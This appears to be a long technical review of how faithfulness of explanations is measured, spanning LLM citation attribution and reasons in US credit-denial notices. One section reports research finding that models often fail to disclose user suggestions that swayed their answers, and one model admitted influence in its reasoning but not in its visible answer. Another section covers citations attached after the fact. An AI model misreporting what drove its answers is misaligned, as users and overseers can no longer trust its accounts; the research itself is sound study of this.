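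*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls an attribution contributive if it identifies the sources that caused a model to write a statement, and corroborative if it identifies sources that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence contributed to the statement but doesn't support it. Faithfulness concerns contributive attribution, although a reader checking a fact mostly needs corroborative attribution.

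### The probability of the same statement

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the two removal tests into a reward for good citations. Write C for the full context, E for the cited sentences and r for the statement. The probability p(r | C) is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token of r in turn. Then:

Prob-Drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

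Prob-Hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Prob-Drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. Prob-Hold is sufficiency with its sign reversed, so higher is better for both. The logarithms are necessary because any particular sentence of 20 words is very improbable, so differences in raw probability would be close to zero. A Prob-Drop of .69 means the statement became half as likely, whatever its initial probability.

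The reward is the sum of the two, in which the full context cancels out:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a short statement has a probability of .60 with the full context, .50 with only the cited sentences and .15 without them. Then Prob-Drop is 1.39, Prob-Hold is −.18 and the reward is 1.20.

Like the earlier removal scores, this reward favours long selections. Citing three random sentences out of 100 should get a reward well below zero, because the other 97 support the statement better. Citing the whole document usually gets a high reward.

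Chuang and colleagues started with a model that already wrote citations. For each statement, they sampled ten candidate citations, about five of them distinct, and kept the one with the highest reward. They excluded candidates longer than 384 tokens unless they came from a single sentence. GPT-4o then judged whether the cited text supported the statement and whether each citation was relevant, and an F1 score combined the two judgements. The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, and average citation lengths over all five datasets.

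| Citation chosen by | F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Greatest length | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Prob-Drop | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Prob-Hold | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Both | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| Both, with no length limit | 68.1 | 121.9 |

Length became a bigger problem when Chuang and colleagues trained the model to prefer the winning citations. These were slightly longer than the originals, and the model learned to cite more. Its citations grew to 152.9 tokens and its F1 fell to 60.5, below where it started. They then padded the shorter losing citations with random nearby sentences so that length no longer distinguished the winners. F1 rose to 71.5, and citations averaged 105.7 tokens. Training followed by selection raised the average F1 over the five datasets from 73.8 to 79.1.

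Those F1 scores measure corroboration. They show that rewarding contributive citations also produces citations that a reader can verify, but not how much more faithful the citations became.

### ContextCite, a ranking of the same sentences

ContextCite gives every sentence in the context a score, in much the same way as LIME:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, with even odds for each, and record the probability of the original response.
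2. Repeat this between 32 and 256 times.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability, converted to log-odds, from which sentences were present. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the scores.

This works with few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

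Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate such rankings with the top-k log-probability drop:

top-k drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without the k highest-scored sentences)

The ContextCite paper measures the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5. For a citation of three sentences, Prob-Drop and the top-3 drop are the same calculation, so an evaluator can compare the citation directly with ContextCite's top three sentences. If the two sets differ in length, matching the number of tokens would be fairer.

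The drop grows with the length of the response, since each token adds to the total. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the average log-likelihood instead and reports a random baseline. In one comparison, removing the top three segments produced a drop of .802 for ContextCite, .879 for SHAP and .917 for the paper's own method, compared with .107 for random segments.

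Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the linear datamodeling score, which tests all the sentences' scores at once. It predicts the effect of many random deletions by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain, then computes the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. An evaluator could apply this to an unranked citation by giving each cited sentence a score of 1 and every other sentence 0. The prediction would be the number of cited sentences that remain. This is cruder than a prediction from real weights, but it penalises citing useless sentences, because they make the count a worse predictor.

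### Comparing the original with a new text

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities that these formulas need. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, have the model write a new text from a reduced prompt and compare it with one sentence of the original output. Write S for the selected prompt sentences and y for the output sentence:

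sufficiency = similarity of y to the text written from S alone

comprehensiveness = similarity of y to the text written without S

Faithfulness Gap = sufficiency − comprehensiveness

High sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good here, which is the reverse of ERASER. These scores measure how much of the original sentence remains, whereas ERASER measures how much confidence the model loses. The best result is a large positive gap (sufficiency minus comprehensiveness). This gap has the same structure as the SelfCite reward but uses similarity instead of log-probability.

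Rezaee and colleagues' main measure of similarity comes from a classifier that judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They ignore "neither" and compute:

similarity = P(entails) / [P(entails) + P(contradicts)]

A new text that never mentions the claim can therefore get a high score. If the classifier gives "entails" .02, "contradicts" .01 and "neither" .97, the similarity is .67.

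The experiment used facts from Wikipedia's information boxes, rewritten as short sentences such as "The debutyear is 1993." Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each wrote a biography from about 15 of these sentences. Several methods then scored each prompt sentence for its influence on an output sentence, and the selected set was every sentence that scored above zero. Rezaee and colleagues' own method is a small network trained on the target model's earlier responses. For the self-explanations, the target model scored the sentences itself. Each cell gives sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the gap.

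| Method | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | .523 / .457 / .066 | .714 / .425 / .289 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' network | .620 / .512 / .108 | .800 / .572 / .228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .625 / .505 / .120 | .805 / .565 / .240 |
| LIME, from outputs only | .659 / .529 / .131 | .839 / .589 / .250 |
| Matching words | .602 / .542 / .060 | .782 / .602 / .180 |
| Random | .408 / .652 / −.244 | .531 / .814 / −.283 |

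Rezaee and colleagues write that their network's gaps exceed those of the self-explanations. This is true for Llama, but Gemma's self-explanations have the largest gap in their column. Gemma's self-explanations do much worse on the paper's other measures. With cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the sentences' meaning, they have a gap of −.065, compared with .023 for the network and .298 for LIME. With a normalised log-likelihood, the gaps are .014, .204 and .421 respectively. Whether Gemma's self-explanations count as good therefore depends on how the evaluator judges that two texts have the same meaning.

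For the four methods between self-explanation and random in the table, sufficiency is exactly .180 higher for Gemma than for Llama, and comprehensiveness is exactly .060 higher. Separate experiments on two models are very unlikely to produce identical differences to three decimal places, so these figures need confirmation before use.

The gap expected by chance isn't always zero either, because it depends on how much of the prompt is selected. The random selections were sparse, so keeping them preserved little of the prompt and removing them left most of it in place. A random half of the prompt would have a gap of about zero. Because each method keeps everything it scores above zero, the size of the selection can differ between methods, and each gap should be compared with that of a random selection of the same size.

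Attention weights are practically never zero, so the rule should select nearly every sentence, and removing those sentences should leave almost no facts. Yet both attention methods had a comprehensiveness of .859 with Gemma, higher than the .814 for sparse random selections. The attention scores may come partly from ignoring "neither", since a text without facts has little to contradict. The model may also not have needed the facts in the prompt.

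### Claims the model already knows

A model can still use what it learned in training after a sentence is deleted from the prompt. Language models are usually trained on Wikipedia, so a model given only a baseball player's name may be able to supply his team and position. Rezaee and colleagues instructed the models to use only the information provided, but an instruction can't guarantee that they do.

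In the earlier SelfCite example, suppose the model had already learned the fact in training, so the statement's probability without the cited sentences is .50 instead of .15. Prob-Drop falls from 1.39 to .18 and the reward falls from 1.20 to 0, although the citation is the same. Prob-Hold doesn't change, but it becomes less informative because the statement would remain likely with almost any citation.

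A model can also misstate a fact that the prompt gives correctly. The prompt for the baseball player Craig Paquette gives his birth date as 28 March 1969, but Llama wrote 1968. The sentence with the birth date is almost certainly the source of that claim. If Llama copied the date correctly when it saw this sentence alone, the new text would contradict the original, and the right source would get a low sufficiency score.

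Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of memory on attribution by training three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and comparing attributions before and after. Each question came with six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents that were new to the model. After training, scores shifted downwards for the three attribution methods that use the probability of the response, including ContextCite.

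The order of the passages changed too. The rankings before and after training scored between .34 and .56 on a measure of agreement that gives most weight to the top places, where 1 means the same order. Two random orders of six passages would average about .33, so some of the rankings agreed little more than they would by chance. Using the scores to identify which passages the model had learned was also close to guessing, which would give an accuracy of .50.

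Trinh and colleagues conclude that a low score is ambiguous, because it can mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content. They say this ambiguity could make SelfCite's reward misleading. The warning is sound for anyone who wants supporting evidence, since a good source could score low. But for the contributive question of whether the passage caused the output, a low score may be correct, as it may be for words that a model names but doesn't need.

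Running the model with no context helps to separate these cases, just as redacting the whole text does for word lists. Trinh and colleagues use this comparison in two scores, utility and removal impact. These have the same form as Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they use accuracy over many questions instead of the probability of one output. For Qwen3-32B before the additional training, the top three passages from the TracLLM method had a utility of 1.00 and a removal impact of .44. These passages were enough to recover the whole benefit of the context, but the other three could still supply more than half of it on their own.

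### Citations attached after the fact

A model can answer from memory and then cite a document that matches its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Their example is a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it looks the same as one from a model that took the answer from the document.

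They looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents. In their set-up, the model writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. They then ran the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase. The phrase alone carries no information about the question, so citing the altered document for it suggests that the model was matching words.

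When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The abstract overstates this result by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited, and doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Relevant documents may also contain real support for the phrase, and the model might have cited some of them on a second run even without the added phrase. Repeating the run without it would show how often this happens. Still, the 12% for random documents is hard to explain except by word matching.

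Wallat and colleagues regard citations as unfaithful by design if a separate search finds them after the answer is written. This seems too strict if faithfulness means naming the sources that affected the answer. SelfCite's model also writes each statement before its citation, yet a removal test can still show that the statement depended on the cited sentences. Writing the statement first is therefore a reason to run the test, but it doesn't prove that the citation is unfaithful.

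### Training a model to say what it used

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) studies a simpler kind of source naming. A model receives a question and a piece of information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's guess or a search result. It must end its reply with a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and names the information its answer depends on, or says "none".

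To find the correct line, they remove the information and ask the question four more times. The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer with the information, or gave that answer in at least three of the runs without it. They leave out the cases in between. If the model already knew the answer, the correct response is therefore "none", which settles Trinh and colleagues' ambiguity in favour of dependence.

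The score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential information named + share of non-influential information not named)

Naming everything scores .50, as does naming nothing, so a model gains nothing by padding its list.

Eleven leading commercial models scored between .50 and .66 on users' suggestions. Most named too few of the suggestions that had changed their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named 10% of them, and GPT-6.1-sol named 17%. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the best score, naming 55% of the suggestions that had changed its answer and 23% of those that had not.

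Zhou and colleagues then trained open models on their own replies, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test. The table gives balanced accuracy on a separate set of questions before and after training. The last column covers only replies that agreed with the user's suggestion.

| Model | All replies | Replies that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | .49 → .86 | .49 → .77 |
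| Qwen3-14B | .80 → .90 | .68 → .82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | .60 → .87 | .64 → .74 |

The last column is the better evidence because a rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score between .76 and .89 on all replies, without using any information about the model. Among replies that agree with the suggestion, the same rule scores .50, so the trained models must have learned something more about when the suggestion mattered. Training on shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B at .50, which rules out the format of the line as the cause of the higher scores. When Qwen3-8B was trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, it scored .74 in the reasoning but only .50 in the final line, which is the part users see.

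The skill transferred only partly. Qwen3-8B improved from .51 to .75 on answers hidden in a question's metadata, which were not part of its training, but only from .62 to .63 on notes in the system prompt. A version trained only on users' suggestions got worse at detecting the influence of search results, falling from .72 to .53.

The trained models scored between .75 and .79 when given two pieces of information that pointed to different answers. Zhou and colleagues removed one piece at a time, which works when the pieces conflict. If two documents gave the same wrong answer, they would duplicate each other like "superb" and "moving", and the correct line by this definition could be "none".

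## The principal reasons in a credit denial notice

US law requires lenders to give unranked explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that turns down an application must send an adverse action notice that states its specific reasons or tells the applicant about the right to ask for them. The reasons must be the "principal reasons" for the decision.

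The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no required number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The notice doesn't need to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

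The CFPB accepts several ways of selecting the reasons. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average for all applicants. Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, where each factor adds its own points, but they give little guidance for a model in which factors interact.

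Creditors must still give reasons for a denial after two recent regulatory changes. The CFPB had advised creditors with complex models not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the agency withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule amending Regulation B kept the notice requirement. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, explains that the rule ended liability under the Act for unintended discriminatory effects, from July 21.

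### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select reasons from a complex model, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from the model's log-odds of default, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability. A higher score is worse for the applicant. The procedure has four steps:

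1. Combine closely related inputs, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors, using a method called Baseline Shapley. This switches the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's one at a time, records how much each switch raises the score, and averages over every possible order.
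4. Name the k factors with the largest contributions.

Nair and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on a neural network trained on 50,000 simulated customers, and they deny applications with a default probability above .25. One denied applicant has a probability of .294, and the reference has .016. The gap in log-odds is 3.24. Length of credit history contributes 1.93 of this, recent credit inquiries 1.17, balances .13, credit utilization .02 and late payments nothing.

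A notice with two reasons would name credit history and inquiries, which seems right. A notice with four would also have to name balances and utilization, although together they account for less than 5% of the gap. Requiring a fixed number of reasons, k, can therefore put trivial factors on a list of principal reasons, and the same number could leave out an important factor for another applicant.

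Grouping also affects which reasons appear. For a second applicant, the two largest ungrouped contributions are the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85) and the total amount past due (1.71), so both reasons in a two-reason notice would be about late payments. After grouping, late payments contribute 4.48 as one factor, and credit history is second at 1.79. Grouping also avoids some out-of-distribution inputs, because the procedure never combines one applicant's number of late accounts with another's amount past due.

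### A gap divided among three factors

Suppose a model adds 4 to the log-odds when a short credit history and high utilization occur together, but nothing when only one does. Many recent inquiries add 1 regardless of the other two factors. The denied applicant has all three problems and the reference has none, so their log-odds differ by 5.

For three factors, the contribution of credit history is:

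⅓ × (its effect when both other factors have the applicant's values)

\+ ⅙ × (the sum of its effects when only one of them does)

\+ ⅓ × (its effect when neither does)

History gets ⅓ × 4 + ⅙ × (4 + 0) + ⅓ × 0 = 2. Utilization also gets 2 and inquiries get 1, so a notice with two reasons lists history and utilization.

### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin and colleagues ask what this selection rule implies about faithfulness. They describe each measure of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgements.

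| Measure | Altered inputs | Judgement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected set | Fall in the score | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The selected set alone | Fall in the score, with the sign reversed | None needed |
| AOPC (comprehensiveness) | The input without the top-ranked features, at several cut-offs | Fall in the score | Average |
| Infidelity | The input after random changes | Squared error in the predicted fall, with the sign reversed | Average |

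The reversed signs make higher values better in every row. Infidelity applies to explanations with numerical scores and treats those scores as predictions of how much the output will change.

AOPC judges each altered input exactly as comprehensiveness does. It differs only in using several of them, which is why it needs a ranking.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They conclude that the measures complete one general requirement in different ways, and that disagreements between them are not just measurement errors. This conclusion fits comprehensiveness and sufficiency well, because a bare list of features can support either claim. But their form only covers measures that compare a fixed model's scores on original and altered inputs, so the shared requirement results partly from which measures they include. Someone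 who thinks faithfulness depends on the model's internal computation could still reject it.

Their proof that the measures can disagree uses the four-feature model described earlier, where sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank two pairs of features in opposite orders. The full proof adds infidelity, which they calculate by removing one feature at a time. It compares three explanations that give each feature a score, and applies sufficiency and comprehensiveness to each explanation's two highest-scored features.

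| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure has a different winner, and for any two of the measures, some pair of explanations comes out in opposite orders.

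The first row also shows that top-k truncation can produce a poor set from a ranking that is exactly right about single removals. The row's scores perfectly predict the effect of removing each feature on its own, yet its top two features do worst of the three pairs on both removal tests. Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the model's score from 20 to 8, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1.

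### The notice as a prediction

The Wells Fargo procedure doesn't include a measure of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues derive one that always agrees with its selections. They treat a notice as a prediction that the score will fall further when more of the named factors change to the reference's values. For a group of factors D, write Δ(D) for the fall in log-odds when every factor in D changes to the reference's value. Then:

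score of a notice = correlation between Δ(D) and (number of named factors in D) / k

The correlation is taken over every group except the empty one and the one containing all m factors. Each group has a weight proportional to

1 / [C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|)]

where |D| is the number of factors in the group and C(m, |D|) is the number of groups of that size. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of the same length, this correlation gives the same order as the average Baseline Shapley contribution of the named factors. The notice with the k largest contributions therefore always has the highest correlation.

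With three factors, all six groups have equal weight. The last two columns show the share of a notice's named factors in each group.

| Factors changed to the reference's values | Fall in log-odds | Notice: history, utilization | Notice: history, inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 4 | ½ | ½ |
| Utilization | 4 | ½ | 0 |
| Inquiries | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| History, utilization | 4 | 1 | ½ |
| History, inquiries | 5 | ½ | 1 |
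| Utilization, inquiries | 5 | ½ | ½ |

The correlation is .64 for the pair history and utilization, and .21 for history and inquiries. It would also be .21 for utilization and inquiries. The average contributions of the three pairs are 2, 1.5 and 1.5 respectively, so both measures rank the pairs in the same order.

In each notice's column, only two rows differ from the average of ½. In one, both named factors change, and the fall in log-odds is the notice's comprehensiveness. In the other, only the unnamed factor changes, and the fall is its sufficiency. With three factors and two reasons, the rule therefore ranks notices by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, the same difference that Zhou and Shah's search maximised. The difference is 4 − 1 = 3 for the notice naming history and utilization and 5 − 4 = 1 for each of the other two. Ranking by comprehensiveness alone would put those two first.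 With more factors, groups that mix named and unnamed factors also affect the result.

Unlike comprehensiveness, this approach tests unranked sets on many altered inputs. The alterations are the same for every notice, and only the prediction differs. This is much like scoring a chatbot's citations by how well they predict the effects of random deletions.

The equivalence holds only when the notices have the same length. A notice that names only history has an average contribution of 2, the same as one that names history and utilization, but its correlation is .37 instead of .64. The average contribution also can't determine how many reasons to give, because adding the next-largest factor never raises it. A longer notice can therefore never score higher than one that names only the largest factor.

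### Choosing the approved profile

Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the legal setting justifies two parts of the rule, the choice of reference and the treatment of joint effects. They leave the correlation itself for future work.

A denial notice has to explain why the creditor denied the application instead of approving it, which supports using a reference close to the standard for approval. One of the CFPB's example methods uses such a reference, applicants at or just above the passing score. Notices are also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and a barely approved applicant is a better guide to that than an outstanding one.

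Nair and colleagues discuss using as the reference the median, the approved point closest to the applicant, or the closest point that changes only some of the factors. They note that the closest approved point differs between applicants, which could be hard to explain to customers. Their illustration instead uses the 75th percentile of each input, after reversing credit age so that higher values mean more risk. The first denied applicant's log-odds are −.88, the cut-off is −1.10 and the reference's log-odds are −4.12. The contributions explain the full 3.24 difference between the applicant and the reference, although a drop of .22 would have reached the cut-off. They therefore mostly describe the difference between a barely approved applicant and a very safe one.

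Even among applicants near the cut-off, the choice of reference can change the leading reason for a denial. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested this in a simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. (Sudjianto is also one of the Wells Fargo authors.) They compared each denied applicant with 50 applicants who had barely passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the denied applicant. Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of denials. Correcting the fitted model's errors, by replacing it with the simulation's true risk formula, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

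One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The table shows the contributions to the log-odds.

| Factor | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | −.07 | 1.14 |
| Late payments | 1.87 | .61 |
| Length of credit history | .40 | .00 |
| Applications for new credit | −.18 | .02 |
| Instalment loans | −.13 | −.01 |
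| Public records | −.13 | .00 |

The random references also used 53% of their credit on average, so revolving credit didn't explain the difference. The similar references all had late payments too, but used only 27% of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large, so the 32% is a better guide to how often the choice matters.

A two-reason notice would name late payments in both cases, but the other reason would change from credit history to revolving credit. Credit history would be a confusing reason because the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. In this simulation, a short history lowers the risk for people who use much of their credit, so the long history counted against this applicant. If the notice said only "length of credit history", most people would take that to mean too short, and the applicant would learn something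 false from a faithful set of reasons.

Both kinds of reference are close to the standard for approval. The random ones resemble the averages in the CFPB's example, while the similar ones match what Shanklin and colleagues prefer, an approved profile near the boundary in the direction of the denied applicant. The legal setting gives a clearer reason to reject the very safe profile than to choose between these two.

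### Dividing a joint effect

If every factor contributes independently, Baseline Shapley gives each one the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score on that factor. When the references are applicants who just passed, the procedure is then the same as the CFPB's first method. It extends that method only when factors interact.

Shanklin and colleagues think the law doesn't specify how to treat interactions. Dividing a joint effect among factors avoids counting all of it for more than one of them. But this supports the ranking only if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the gap. Neither the regulation nor its interpretation says they are, and a notice doesn't report shares.

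Their counterexample has four factors. As in the three-factor example, a short history and high utilization together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley gives history and utilization 2 each, so a two-reason notice names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilization would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had the wrong utilization figure, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

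The two removal tests give conflicting results for this notice as well. Late payments and utilization have a comprehensiveness of 7, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries. But late payments and inquiries do better on sufficiency, with a loss of 4 compared with 6.5. An applicant looking for errors needs to see late payments and utilization, because changing those two factors would improve the application more.

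Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose the model adds a single penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for this applicant. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would appear to have no effect. This is the same problem as with "superb" and "moving", where each word could stand in for the other. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule, and ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to justify how it serves the purpose of the notice.

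The grouping step can partly solve this problem. If history and utilization formed one factor, it would contribute 4 and come first. But Nair and colleagues group correlated inputs, and inputs can interact without being correlated. A broad group also makes the reason less specific. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, a large contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or high utilization.

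### Asking a language model for four reasons

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested whether language models could supply the reasons instead. They trained two credit models, a logistic regression and a tree-based XGBoost model, on 39,239 loans with 24 features. They then gave language models a borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and asked for either the four most important features or a ranking of all 24. The four-feature request was meant to resemble the short lists in credit explanations. It asked for the features in order, but the main score ignored the order:

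overlap = (number of named features in the reference's top four) / 4

The reference for XGBoost was SHAP. For the logistic regression, it was each coefficient multiplied by the borrower's value for that feature. One version of the language model's prompt also included two solved examples. The table gives average overlaps for about 500 borrowers. Its last row is the overlap expected from four features chosen at random, 4/24.

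| Language model | Logistic, no examples | Logistic, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | .199 | .515 | .214 | .383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .064 | .415 | .233 | .321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .067 | .182 | .102 | .204 |
| Random features | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 |

Without examples, the language models did little better than chance, and in three cases they did worse. For the logistic regression, 381 of Claude's 500 lists shared no features with the reference, compared with about 228 expected from random lists. Guessing alone would not produce such a consistent mismatch, which means that Claude's lists and the reference reflected different criteria for importance.

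The short lists can be roughly compared with the full rankings. When GPT-4-turbo ranked all 24 features for the logistic regression without examples, its top five had an overlap of .392 with the reference's top five, where chance is .208. Its separate list of four was barely above chance. Claude also did better with the full ranking, but only reached chance level. Asking for a short list can therefore produce a worse set than taking the top of a longer ranking. Scoring the first four features of each ranking would have made the comparison exact. Gemini didn't return a single complete ranking in nearly 2,000 attempts, so only its short lists could be scored.

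Geng and colleagues conclude that language models shouldn't replace formal attribution methods in credit decisions, but can restate the results of those methods. When the prompt supplied the reference ranking, the models copied it correctly in all but one of 3,000 outputs. The exception changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name.

The advice is sensible, but low overlap doesn't show that the lists were unfaithful. One reference ranking has a borrower's highest and lowest FICO credit scores in the first two places, although they differ by only four points in the paper's sample borrowers. A list that includes just one of them loses a quarter of the available overlap, even though it omits almost no information. Grouping the two scores, as Nair and colleagues would, removes this penalty.

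The test also differs from a real denial notice. The credit model predicted that half of the sampled borrowers would repay, and a lender couldn't give the features behind that prediction as reasons for a denial. The reference rankings can also include features that lowered the predicted risk, which a lender couldn't give as reasons either.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with a reference doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and they never change the named features to see how the credit model's output changes. A removal test would use only denied applicants, replace their four named features with the values of someone who barely passed, and record the fall in log-odds. Running the same test on the reference's top four features and on four random features would show how much the low overlap matters.

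## One example scored in several ways: where the cases agree and differ

In all eight cases, someone alters an input and compares the model's outputs. The cases differ in who decides how many features the set contains and in what the evaluator compares the set's score with.

| Case | Who fixes the set size | What the score records | Baseline | How rankings come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER benchmark | The evaluator, from the average human highlight or five shares of the text | Fall in probability | Random rankings, listed alongside | Cut at one length, or averaged over the five shares |
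| Human highlights | The annotator | Fall in probability, rescaled by the null difference | The empty text | No rankings |
| ChatGPT's most important words | The evaluator, about a fifth of the sentence | Fall in stated confidence, and changed answers | None | Cut to the same number of words, with random tie-breaking |
| Words a model says it needs | The model | Whether the answer becomes "unknown" | None | No rankings |
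| Sets found by search | The evaluator, at four shares of the text | Fall in probability, averaged over the four | The best of 1,000 random sets | Cut at the same four shares |
| Phrase pairs | The length of the top phrase pairs | Changed answers | Random selections of the same average length | Cut to the same number of words |
| Prompt sentences behind a generated text | The scoring method | Similarity of a new text to the original | Sparse random selections | Every sentence with a score above zero |
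| Reasons for a credit denial | The lender | Fall in the log-odds of default | An approved applicant | The k largest contributions |

A long selection has an advantage when the annotator, the model or the scoring method decides its length. Of the eight cases, only ERASER and the phrase-pair study report the average score of random selections of about the same size. Several of the other scores were hard to judge partly because they lacked this comparison.

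The four-word review shows how much these choices can change a verdict. Its words are "superb" (A), "moving" (B), "drama" (C) and "today" (D), and the full review gets a probability of .95 for "positive". This table gives the comprehensiveness of every set of one, two or three words.

| Set size | Comprehensiveness of each set | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A .11, B .07, C .03, D 0 | .0525 |
| 2 | AB .35, AC .15, AD .11, BC .10, BD .07, CD .03 | .135 |
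| 3 | ABC .45, ABD .35, ACD .15, BCD .10 | .2625 |

The probabilities are invented, so every calculation from them below illustrates a method and is not evidence about a real model.

### A set against a ranking

Suppose one explanation is the ranking A, B, C, D and another is the unranked set {A, B}. Top-k truncation at two words reduces the ranking to {A, B}, so both explanations score .35. Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's lists with rankings this way. The tie is fair because both name the same two words, but the score doesn't reflect that the ranking puts A ("superb") first.

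Averaging over several cut-offs, as AOPC does, gives credit for order. An evaluator can still score the unranked set by treating it as a ranking with ties, with A and B tied for first and C and D tied for last. When a cut-off falls inside a tied group, the evaluator averages the score over the words that could fill the remaining places.

| Cut-off | Ranking A, B, C, D | Set {A, B}, tied words in random order |
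|---|---|---|
| 1 word | .11 | A or B: (.11 + .07)/2 = .09 |
| 2 words | .35 | .35 |
| 3 words | .45 | ABC or ABD: (.45 + .35)/2 = .40 |
| Mean | .303 | .28 |

The ranking now beats the set by .023. Most of that comes from the cut-off at three words, where the ranking gains .05 by placing "drama" above "today". It gains only .02 by placing "superb" above "moving". The set therefore loses more by not ranking the words it left out than by not ranking the words it selected.

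Longer texts make this worse. In a 100-word review, ERASER's cut-offs remove 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 words. For a set of three words, four of the five cut-offs remove the whole set plus 2 to 47 other words chosen at random. The average would mostly measure the effect of removing random words and would never include the effect of removing exactly the three selected words.

### Ties in search results

People who evaluate search engines have dealt with the same problem for decades. An engine that orders pages by number of clicks gives many pages the same score. Precision at k, the share of the first k results that are relevant, then depends on which of the tied pages happen to come first. McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, found that the choice among equally valid orders could change which scoring method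 looked better. They proposed averaging over all the valid orders, and worked out formulas that give this average without listing the orders. For precision at k:

expected precision = (1/k) × [R + r × (k − t)/n]

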